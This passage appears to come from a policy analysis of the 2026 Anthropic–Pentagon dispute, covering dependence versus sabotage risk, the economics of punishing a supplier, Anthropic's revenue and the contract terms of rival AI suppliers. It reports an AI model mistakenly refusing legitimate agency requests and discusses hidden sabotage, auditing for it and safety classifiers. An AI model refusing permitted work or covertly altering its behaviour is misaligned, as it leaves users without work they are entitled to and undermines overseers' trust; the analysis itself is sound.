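The government repeatedly cited this incident in its briefs, and the D.C. Circuit majority counted refusals of government users' requests in the Pentagon's favor. Judge Lin considered the incident harmless. She found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

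The incident does support part of the government's case, because it shows that a developer's safety measures can get in the way of legitimate public work even when the developer wants to help. The problem also took time to fix. An email from the contract talks, which began in December 2025, described it as "now almost resolved". A delay like that could lead to deaths in a fast-moving epidemic, and a commander in combat would have even less time to wait.

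It is poor evidence of sabotage, though. The refusals appeared on the screen, so the agency knew about them, and it could have used another tool in the meantime. It also wasn't using Claude Gov, the version meant to refuse less.

The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause would not have helped either, because the agency's problem was how the software behaved. Contract permissions don't determine which requests a model refuses, so a user whose contract permits everything could still get a refusal. To prevent similar incidents, an agency would need a performance guarantee, such as a maximum rate of mistaken refusals on an agreed set of tasks and a deadline for repairs.

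### Sabotage and dependence are different risks

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from using "risk" for two different problems, sabotage and dependence. Sabotage means that a supplier secretly makes its product do harm. Dependence means that the military relies so heavily on a supplier, even an honest one, that the supplier's ordinary, open decisions affect what the military can do.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how dependence gives a supplier influence over military decisions. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments behind it, but it fits the Anthropic dispute well. They identify five ways this can happen:

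- The supplier forbids some uses, in the contract or through training.
- It changes the model, and the new version behaves differently.
- It withdraws the model, delays it or raises the price, or merely could.
- It knows more than the military about why the model refused or altered something.
- Military staff get used to what the product allows and stop planning for anything else.

Wei and Shu point out that none of these requires bad intent. Thayer's institute similarly argued to the D.C. Circuit that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

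The Pentagon did depend on Claude. Hegseth gave the department six months to replace it, and the removal took about seven. If Anthropic had stopped cooperating in February, some military systems would have had to keep running on a model that nobody was improving. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another vendor, which made an abrupt break unlikely. But his emailed offers were not contractually binding, and a later chief executive might not have honored them.

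Excluding Anthropic did little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on its AI suppliers. Only a few companies make frontier models, and the Pentagon was left with one fewer. Its remaining suppliers can still raise prices, change their models or go out of business. They may also have gained influence, since the department has fewer alternatives if it has a dispute with one of them. Exclusion makes more sense as a response to sabotage, but the evidence for sabotage was weak.

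Many people with experience of running the military sided with Anthropic in court. Former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers filed a joint brief for the company in the D.C. Circuit, a group of former national security officials filed another, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, joined a third. The court listed fifteen supporting briefs for Anthropic and only one, from Thayer, for the government. These briefs are some evidence that even people who know what commanders need thought the designation was excessive. They are weaker evidence that those people approved of the two limits, because someone who opposes all vendor limits could still object to treating an American supplier as a security threat.

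Judge Lin also pointed out that her first injunction had been in force for five months and that the government hadn't shown any resulting harm. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because throughout that period the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems and the section 4713 exclusion was in force.

### What the Pentagon could have done instead

Both exclusion statutes can be used only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The judges pressed both sides on such alternatives in May, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The majority later accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

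This argument has some merit, because a large contractor may use Claude in dozens of places and not have a full list. But the Pentagon can't remove a product without finding out where it is. The clean break let the department skip judging how risky each use was, and that judgment might have shown that most of the uses could stay.

One alternative is to make models easy to swap. Wei and Shu propose that the government put its own software between AI models and their users. The software picks a suitable model for each request and sends the request on. The answer comes back in a standard format, and the software checks it against the government's rules, records it and passes it to a person for approval. If Claude refuses a request, the software can send it to another company's model. If every model is unavailable, the system falls back on a simpler method that staff have practiced.

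This would deal with most of the dependence problem, but it would take more work. Two models can give quite different answers to the same request, so the Pentagon would have to test each of them for each task. It would also have to keep them all cleared for classified work. The second-best model may also be noticeably worse than the best. Wei and Shu suggest that before buying a system, the military should ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. In February 2026, the answer was probably no for some of the systems that used Claude.

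The Pentagon can also negotiate a contractual right to keep an approved version for as long as it likes, and to go back to it if a new one disappoints. That protects the department from an unwelcome change at a bad moment, but it does not answer the majority's point about amber, since the approved version still gets older. The right works best alongside a second supplier, because the department can use the old model while it prepares the new one.

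A more ambitious option is to buy the right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a guide that the Pentagon published in August 2025 to help its contracting officers obtain such rights in military AI systems, so that the department could upgrade them with or without the contractor. If the Pentagon could retrain Claude, it would no longer have to accept Anthropic's choices about the next version. But a frontier model's weights are its developer's most valuable property, so the price would be very high, and the Pentagon would need engineers who could retrain a model without damaging it. Buying these rights is more realistic for a small model built for one military task.

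Better testing would be the best defense against sabotage. Marks and colleagues' experiment suggests that auditors need a model's weights and training data, and the Pentagon could require suppliers to give both to an independent laboratory under strict secrecy. Every frontier developer should face the same audit, whatever its opinions. Even a good audit can miss things, so the most dangerous systems would still need safeguards such as a person who approves each strike and a second system that checks the first.

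The two sides could also have agreed in advance on how to end the contract. It might have required the developer to keep supplying the approved version for a year after either side gave notice, to add no new limits in that time, and to help train its replacement. Amodei's offers suggest Anthropic would have accepted something like this. A year seems about right, since the removal took longer than the six months Hegseth first allowed.

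These measures would protect the Pentagon from a sudden loss of Claude and, less reliably, from a hidden change to it. They wouldn't let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It would need a supplier that agreed to those uses.

### Limits written by Congress

If a statute banned a use, an "all lawful uses" term would exclude that use, and the developer wouldn't need its own limit. This would address both Thayer's objection that profit-seeking companies shouldn't define the terms of war and Amodei's complaint that the law on surveillance is out of date. A statute would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limit by switching companies.

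On surveillance, Congress has come fairly close to restricting government purchases of personal data. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress. The bill covered buying records but not analyzing them, so agencies could still have run an AI model over data they had lawfully obtained in some other way. A law that matched Anthropic's limit would also have to cover the analysis.

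The laws on autonomous weapons that Congress had passed by the end of 2024 mostly require the Pentagon to keep it informed. The annual defense authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its directive on autonomy in weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the main rule is still the Pentagon's own directive. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve each target.

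A statute on autonomous weapons would be hard to write well. Congress would have to decide whether a person must approve every strike or may approve a type of target in a certain area for a few hours. The statute would also need to exempt missile defenses, which have to react faster than people can. Anthropic objected that current models are unreliable, so a permanent ban would go further than the company asked. Congress could instead forbid using a model to select and attack people until the model passes a specified test, and require the Pentagon to report the results.

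However, legislation is slow, and models improve within months. Secrecy would also make a law hard to enforce. Members of Congress can't easily check what the military does with a model on a classified network, and a person whose records an agency had analyzed in secret would rarely know enough to sue. A developer's limits are hard to enforce for the same reason, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, but Congress can demand records and withhold money.

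Congress could also narrow the exclusion power by amending section 4713 so that a limit stated openly in a contract doesn't count as a supply chain risk without some evidence of hidden tampering. It could also bar the official negotiating a contract from writing the risk assessment on the other party. The Pentagon could still exclude a supplier that planted a backdoor, and stop buying from one whose terms it disliked.

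## Why would a government punish a supplier instead of simply buying elsewhere?

Buying elsewhere causes a government little trouble and is legally safe. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, accepted that the Pentagon could have ended its own contract with the company without exceeding its authority. Punishing Anthropic led to two lawsuits and deprived the military of a product that Hegseth had praised. Punishment can still make sense if a government expects it to change what suppliers agree to.

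### When refusing is worth it to a developer

Suppose a developer puts a monetary value on keeping a usage limit, counting both its founders' moral convictions and practical benefits such as retaining engineers who would otherwise quit. The developer refuses to drop the limit if this value is higher than the cost of refusing.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and all of them cover a single year. If the government simply buys elsewhere, refusal costs the developer $100 million in lost sales. Now the government threatens a penalty that would cost another $2 billion, and the developer sees a 50% chance that the penalty will survive in court. The expected cost of refusing becomes:

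$100 million + (0.5 × $2 billion) = $1.1 billion

The penalty changes the decision only for developers that place an intermediate value on the limit, such as $600 million. A developer that values it at $50 million would have given in without the penalty, and one that values it at $3 billion refuses either way.

If the penalty has only a 10% chance of surviving in court, the expected cost falls to $300 million and the developer in the middle refuses again. But this assumes that a company that wins in court gets everything back. If customers leave during the case and even a winning company ends up $400 million worse off, the expected cost at even odds rises by $200 million, to $1.3 billion. A government can therefore deter some developers with a penalty that it expects a court to strike down.

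Anthropic acted like a developer above the range. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Replying to Hegseth's February 27 post, it wrote that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Any company has reason to say this, true or not, because a government has less reason to threaten a company it expects not to give in. But Anthropic probably meant it, since it had refused the day before the deadline, knowing what Hegseth had threatened. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that in October the company still had no plans to change its behavior.

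### When punishing is worth it to a government

A government loses almost nothing by making a threat that works. But if the developer refuses, the government loses a lot by carrying out the threat, and doing so can't undo the refusal. When the developer still won't give in, the government gains only if the punishment makes other suppliers more willing to accept its terms.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are four other suppliers and the government values an unrestricted contract with each at $500 million a year. Punishing one developer makes each of the others 30 percentage points more likely to accept such a contract. The expected gain is 4 × 0.3 × $500 million, or $600 million. The government also loses $250 million from using worse models, $10 million on lawsuits and $200 million because nervous contractors charge more. These costs total $460 million, which leaves an expected net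 gain of $140 million.

If the other suppliers were already likely to accept, the punishment might raise the chance that they accept by only 10 percentage points. The gain would then be $200 million, less than half the cost. This makes deterrence a less convincing explanation for the Anthropic case, because Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns. If he was right, punishing Anthropic could have done little to make them more compliant. He may have wanted to prevent future refusals, since a vendor that accepts every use today might want limits once its models can do more.

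Frightening contractors clearly does some harm, though it is hard to measure how much. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some had to rebuild products for the military because they had used Claude to help make them. The associations also feared that officials could punish their members too, without findings or any process. A company that fears this may charge the government more or keep its newest products out of government work. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation predicted higher prices and lower quality because fewer developers would compete for agencies' business.

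Contractors and taxpayers pay most of these costs over several years, while the president or secretary who orders the punishment can get political credit the same day. An official may therefore gain from a punishment that leaves the government as a whole worse off.

### Reputation for toughness

The economist Reinhard Selten studied the logic of fighting one opponent to deter others in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the chain responds with a price war, both earn nothing.

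Selten showed that fighting the first few rivals can't scare off the rest if everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the 19th town, the next to last, knows that a fight there can't affect the last town, so it enters too. The same reasoning works backwards to the first town, and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found the common-sense strategy of fighting early rivals more convincing than his own proof.

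David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), resolved the chain-store paradox by making rivals unsure of the chain's motives. If rivals see even a small chance that the chain likes fighting them, a chain that doesn't can profit by acting as if it does. By the same logic, a government can gain from seeming angrier than its interests justify.

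The Pentagon may punish one developer that asks for a limit in order to deter others, much as a chain store may fight one new rival to discourage the next. This works only if other developers see the punishment, so a furious post on X is more useful than a quiet termination letter. They also have to know what the punishment was for. Trump attacked Anthropic both for its terms of service and for being "radical left". Another developer could have concluded that it should drop its limits, or that it should keep them and speak more favorably of the president. The second conclusion would not help the Pentagon get the contract terms it wants.

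Anthropic also had a reputation to protect. It sells to thousands of businesses, and a company that drops a published commitment when one customer threatens it can expect more threats. When both sides are protecting their reputations, they may fight much harder than the contract alone would justify.

### Hold-up and incomplete contracts

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described another reason for buyers and suppliers to fight in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a publisher pays a printer $5,500 a day to use a press, and the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the printer has installed the press, the first publisher can threaten to leave and push the price down by almost $2,000 a day. Economists call this hold-up, and it can happen whenever one side has made an investment that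 is worth much less in a deal with anyone else.

Each side in the Anthropic dispute could accuse the other of taking advantage of commitments it had already made. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems and couldn't replace it quickly, and Hegseth wrote that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic had gone through long security vetting and trained Claude Gov before the Pentagon demanded new terms. Anthropic has the better complaint, because its two limits had been in force from the start and it wasn't using the Pentagon's dependence to get anything new. The Pentagon could fairly reply that the talks were about a new platform, and neither side had promised anything about that.

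A buyer that depends on one supplier usually solves the problem by adding a second. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). It could have done this without calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Hold-up is possible partly because contracts are incomplete, as nobody can list every future situation. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that what matters is who decides in the situations a contract leaves out. An "all lawful uses" term gives that right to the government, even for uses nobody had imagined at signing. This helps explain why the two sides fought so hard over two uses, even if the Pentagon had no immediate plans for either.

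### The power of a dominant buyer

Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) introduced the term "monopsony" for a market with a single buyer. A monopsonist can pay less than competing buyers would because its suppliers can't sell to anyone else. The Pentagon has almost this much power over companies that build submarines, but very little over AI developers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so canceling them would put little pressure on the company.

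Hegseth's secondary boycott relied on the Pentagon's power over defense contractors. A company that sells mostly to the military will drop a software supplier before it gives up its military sales. According to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the courts in March that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone. He thought the government's actions could cost multiple billions across the whole business. Most of the feared loss would therefore have come from customers other than the Pentagon.

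### Four explanations of the 2026 case

Punishing a supplier could be economically rational, but officials may have had other reasons. Four possible explanations are a security threat, deterrence of other suppliers, partisan hostility, and bargaining that escalated out of control.

The government's actions fit a fear of dependence better than a fear of sabotage. Officials who feared sabotage would probably have assessed the danger before announcing it, removed Claude from the most sensitive systems first, and kept their distance from Anthropic afterwards. Instead, Michael wrote his assessment after Hegseth's announcement, the federal housing regulator dropped Claude months before the military finished doing so, and agencies were soon discussing Mythos with Anthropic. A fear of dependence explains why the Pentagon spent seven months removing Claude and brought in more suppliers, but not why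 Trump ordered the Treasury to stop using Claude too.

A government trying to deter other suppliers would punish publicly and harshly, set a clear rule, and make it obvious how to avoid punishment. Much of the record fits this pattern. Hegseth's January memorandum set the same rule for every AI contract, his ultimatum specified exactly how Anthropic could avoid the penalty, and he announced the penalty on X before the paperwork existed. Judge Lin also found that officials wanted to make an example of the company, though for its criticism rather than its refusal. Michael's "very close" email of March 4 is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether he expected a deal on the Pentagon's terms, which would have shown other developers that the threat worked, or a compromise, which would have encouraged them to hold out.

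If partisan hostility were the reason, the government would have punished Anthropic whatever it signed, and a friendlier company could keep similar limits. Trump's language fits this explanation, and so does his order's extension to agencies that had no part in the dispute. But the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreement with Anthropic despite the feud, and Hegseth offered to drop his threat in return for Anthropic's signature. A good test would be whether the Pentagon allowed OpenAI limits that it refused Anthropic, which depends on how restrictive OpenAI's terms really are.

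Anthropic still expects hostility over its views on safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." This is weak evidence about what officials were thinking in February, since companies list almost every possible risk before they sell shares.

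The fourth explanation is that neither side wanted this outcome. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by making it harder for himself to back down, for example with a public pledge. If both sides do this, neither can retreat, and both may end up with a result they dislike. Hegseth's ultimatum and Amodei's public refusal were both commitments of this kind. This explains why Hegseth made two contradictory threats and why Michael was still trading drafts after the penalties began. It fits less well with Trump's post, which came over an hour before the deadline, although Anthropic had already refused in public. It also doesn't explain why the government kept fighting after it lost in court in March and August, when both sides had had time to calm down.

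No single explanation covers everything. Bargaining that escalated seems to best explain how the punishment started. Deterrence gave the government a reason not to back down later, because other suppliers would have learned from a retreat that they could outlast the government. Hostility probably explains why the punishment spread beyond the Pentagon. The motives could easily have differed at each stage, because Michael ran the negotiation, Hegseth issued the ultimatum and Trump ordered the government-wide ban. The risk of sabotage is the weakest explanation, though concern about dependence may well have influenced the decision to remove Claude from military systems.

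### What the punishment cost Anthropic in the spring

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public sector business, told the courts he expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and projected Pentagon revenue. Annualized revenue from public sector customers had grown fourfold between December and January, and he had expected it to pass half a billion dollars in 2026.

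Companies outside defense also pulled back. According to The Standard, Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave these examples:

- The partner that moved its Food and Drug Administration work to another model wiped out more than $100 million in expected future sales.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
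- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon.

A national grocery chain and a drug company also hesitated to work with Anthropic, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation noted, citing Anthropic's court filings.

Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win an emergency order, so its executives had a strong reason to emphasize bad news. A disrupted negotiation can still end in a sale. Apart from the Food and Drug Administration work, the only existing contracts with a stated reduction came to $20 million. That is far less than the multiple billions Rao forecast, but it covers less than two weeks.

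Rao's forecast is compatible with Anthropic's assurance to customers that the designation "doesn't (and can't)" limit work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. He was predicting how cautious customers would be, and had adjusted his estimate for "how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading". More than a hundred customers had already asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and many companies would rather switch software than pay lawyers to determine whether a post on X applies to them.

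### Revenue and market value since then

Despite this, Anthropic grew very fast in 2026. Its growth is usually measured by revenue run rate, which companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). The early figures come from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) and from Anthropic's announcements, which Willison collected. The summer figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and the October estimate comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The figures for the company's value come from Fortune (2026), which reported the price investors paid in February, and PitchBook (2026), which gave a mid-year figure.

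| 2026 | Revenue run rate | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $9 billion | |
| February | About $14 billion | About $380 billion |
| Early March | Over $19 billion | |
| Early April | Over $30 billion | |
| May to early June | Over $47 billion | $965 billion |
| Summer | Over $65 billion | |
| End of October | About $80 billion | |
| November 19 | | About $1.7 trillion |

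The last value comes from Anthropic's first day on the stock market. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. At the day's high of $114.99, it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. That price implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion.

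The worst fears did not come true. Rao had warned that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive, but Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and then held the largest share sale in history. It also kept its business customers, who had the most reason to worry about offending the government. PitchBook estimated that these customers provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than a thousand of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year.

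The punishment may still have hurt Anthropic. Measuring the harm would require comparing the company's revenue with what it would have earned without the dispute, which nobody can observe. Anthropic was already growing very fast, and its run rate had more than doubled in the two months before the designation. The quarterly figures that Sacra took from the prospectus add up to about $33.2 billion in revenue for the first three quarters. If the punishment had cost the company $2 billion in that time, it would otherwise have earned about $35.2 billion, and growth would look very fast in either case. Some customers may also have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, and their spending would hide losses elsewhere.

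The full punishment also lasted only four weeks. Rao's forecast assumed that the government's measures would stay in force, but Judge Lin blocked most of them on March 26. Since then, the company has mostly operated under the narrower section 4713 exclusion, so we can't infer from its revenue what a year of Hegseth's boycott would have done.

The slowdown in growth in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%, is poor evidence of harm because very high growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion only five days before the quarter ended. The share price isn't much help either, since investors knew about the dispute when they bought and might have paid more without it.

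Some costs could appear later. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also reports warnings of lost revenue and disruption. SpaceX gave investors a similar warning about its relations with US agencies, so these warnings are partly routine. The point about contracts is more specific and fairly plausible. A bank may demand the right to leave if the government blacklists Claude again but keep paying the same price, so Anthropic's revenue would not fall until the bank left.

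Growth has also made a similar threat less serious for Anthropic. A $2 billion loss was more than a fifth of its annualized revenue at the start of 2026, but only 2.5% by the end of October. The same boycott could put a developer with $500 million in revenue out of business before a court ruled, even if its lawyers were sure it would win.

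## Who took over the work, and on what terms?

The Pentagon had already found a second AI supplier for classified work when Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on February 24, 2026. xAI had agreed by February 23 to put its Grok models on classified systems, according to news coverage that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a July letter to Hegseth. OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, and Google followed in late April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced eight suppliers for its classified networks, including all three.

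The terms these companies accepted help explain why the government punished Anthropic. If they all gave up every limit, the Pentagon was applying the same rule to every company, and only Anthropic rejected it. If one of them kept a limit that Anthropic had wanted, that rule can't fully explain the punishment.

### Eight suppliers for classified networks

The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: OpenAI; Google; SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI; the chipmaker Nvidia; the startup Reflection; and the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The Pentagon cleared their products for Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7 systems, which are the most highly classified, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

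Not all of the eight companies could replace Claude. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as sources of models. Amazon and Microsoft supply the computing services that models run on.

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | Permitted use | Wording on autonomous weapons | Wording on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
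| xAI | By February 23 | Any lawful use | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended by March 2 | All lawful purposes | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Google | Late April | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | The same sentence covers both |
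| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | May 1 | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |

Some of the eight had signed contracts by May 1, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it was paying for them.

Most of the contract language is still secret. OpenAI has published excerpts, and Google's wording is known only from press reports. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it did not offer Anthropic.

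### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic refused. OpenAI also announced three "red lines". Two of them, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, resemble Anthropic's, and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But these red lines bind the Pentagon only if the contract includes them, and the published clauses are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced.

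The weapons clause restates the law and adds no limit of its own. It stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect where none of these requires it. The Pentagon's own directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its rules. The published text clearly supports this only for the requirement to test autonomous systems, where it cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023. The sentence about human control has no date and refers to department policy in general. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some type of drone, it could argue that the clause no longer covered that drone. Parts of the contract that OpenAI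 hasn't published may settle the point.

A clause that restates the law can still be useful. If the Pentagon broke its own directive while using an OpenAI model, it would also break its contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI could terminate the contract. Without the clause, OpenAI might have no legal ground to complain.

### Purchased data and the March 2 amendment

OpenAI's first surveillance clause was weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and listed the laws the Pentagon would follow. Almost any internal rule would make monitoring "constrained", and the government could argue that location records anyone can buy aren't private. An agency that bought a year of phone records for a whole city could probably have used OpenAI's models to reconstruct each resident's life.

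After heavy criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter terms on March 2. They bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. They also bar it from deliberately tracking or monitoring them, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

This is a real limit, because US agencies can legally buy such data and, in many cases, analyze it. Using purchased records to reconstruct the lives of a city's residents would now break the contract, even if it were legal.

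The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, though. If analysts searched a city's records for foreign agents' phones, the Pentagon could say it wasn't deliberately tracking the residents whose movements it processed. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

The new language also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. But the sentence about purchased data would then have almost no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless.

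OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This promise is not in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI released, so it is unclear whether it is binding. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's muddled messages that week raised further doubts about how much it would do for the government.

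The amendment covers purchased data, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about. In his leaked March memo, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the analysis of bulk acquired data. If he is right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a limit similar to one it had just asked Anthropic to drop. It may also have been ready to give Anthropic similar language, since Michael was still sending Amodei drafts on March 4.

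The Pentagon accepted a limit stricter than the law within three days of announcing Anthropic's punishment, which makes it hard to believe it considered every such limit intolerable. It may have seen the wording in OpenAI's contract as harmless because, according to OpenAI, it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the same wording should have been harmless in Anthropic's contract.

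OpenAI won no comparable concession on weapons, at least in the published text. Anthropic wanted to keep current models out of lethal autonomous warfare regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's contract defers to that policy.

### Amodei's criticism and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards to cover what its contract leaves open. It trains its models to refuse some requests and runs classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. It keeps "full discretion" over these safeguards, supplies its models only through the cloud, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government.

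In his memo, Amodei dismissed this kind of "safety layer" as about 20% real and 80% "safety theater" in military settings. He argued mainly that a model lacks the context to determine whether a use is forbidden. For example, a request to match a truck in a photograph to a list of targets looks the same whether an officer will review the answer or a missile will launch automatically. A table of phone locations may not show whether the agency bought it from an American data broker or collected it abroad.

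OpenAI had published its defense before the memo leaked, in response to an earlier public statement by Anthropic. It wrote that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It added that other developers had reduced their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That fairly describes how Anthropic supplied Claude Gov. OpenAI's engineers could also notice some context that a classifier misses, although a small team can't follow every request.

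OpenAI is less convincing when it says that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. It argues that such weapons would need "edge deployment", or running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone's own computer. This is true of a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data center could choose targets and send them to drones over a working radio link, with nobody checking its choices.

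Anthropic had the clearer prohibition, but OpenAI had better ways to detect violations. A contract could include both, though the Pentagon would presumably have resisted this because a developer that can detect forbidden uses can also interrupt them.

OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's security case against Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in combat, but Anthropic had no technical means of doing so after delivering the model. OpenAI runs its own safeguards on a live service and can update them, so it could come much closer to doing what Michael feared. The D.C. Circuit majority treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk, and OpenAI also builds restrictions into its models.

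The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. But that trust concerned OpenAI's behavior and did not reduce its technical power. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI developer the same terms.

### Google's wording

Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported that one sentence of the contract also deals with autonomous weapons and with mass surveillance inside the United States. It states that Google's system "is not intended for" these purposes and that the Pentagon "should not" use it for them, and it ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

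Contracts usually impose duties with words like "shall" or "must". The phrases "is not intended for" and "should not" sound more like a shared expectation, so Google might struggle to persuade a court that the Pentagon had broken a promise. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that critics of both Google's and OpenAI's agreements consider the relevant language non-binding.

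The sentence's last phrase, "without appropriate human oversight and control", is also ambiguous. If it applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the contract permits mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable official supervises it. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because its reference to autonomous weapons includes choosing targets.

Google also has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own. According to press reports, Google's contract gives it no right to veto lawful operations. Based on the available wording, Google would find it harder than OpenAI to stop a use it objected to.

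Google did hold back in another way. Bloomberg reported that in February it quietly left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". By dropping out, it avoided building a weapon system and didn't have to ask the Pentagon to accept any restriction, so the Pentagon had no refusal to punish. Leaving the contest doesn't limit how the Pentagon uses Gemini, however.

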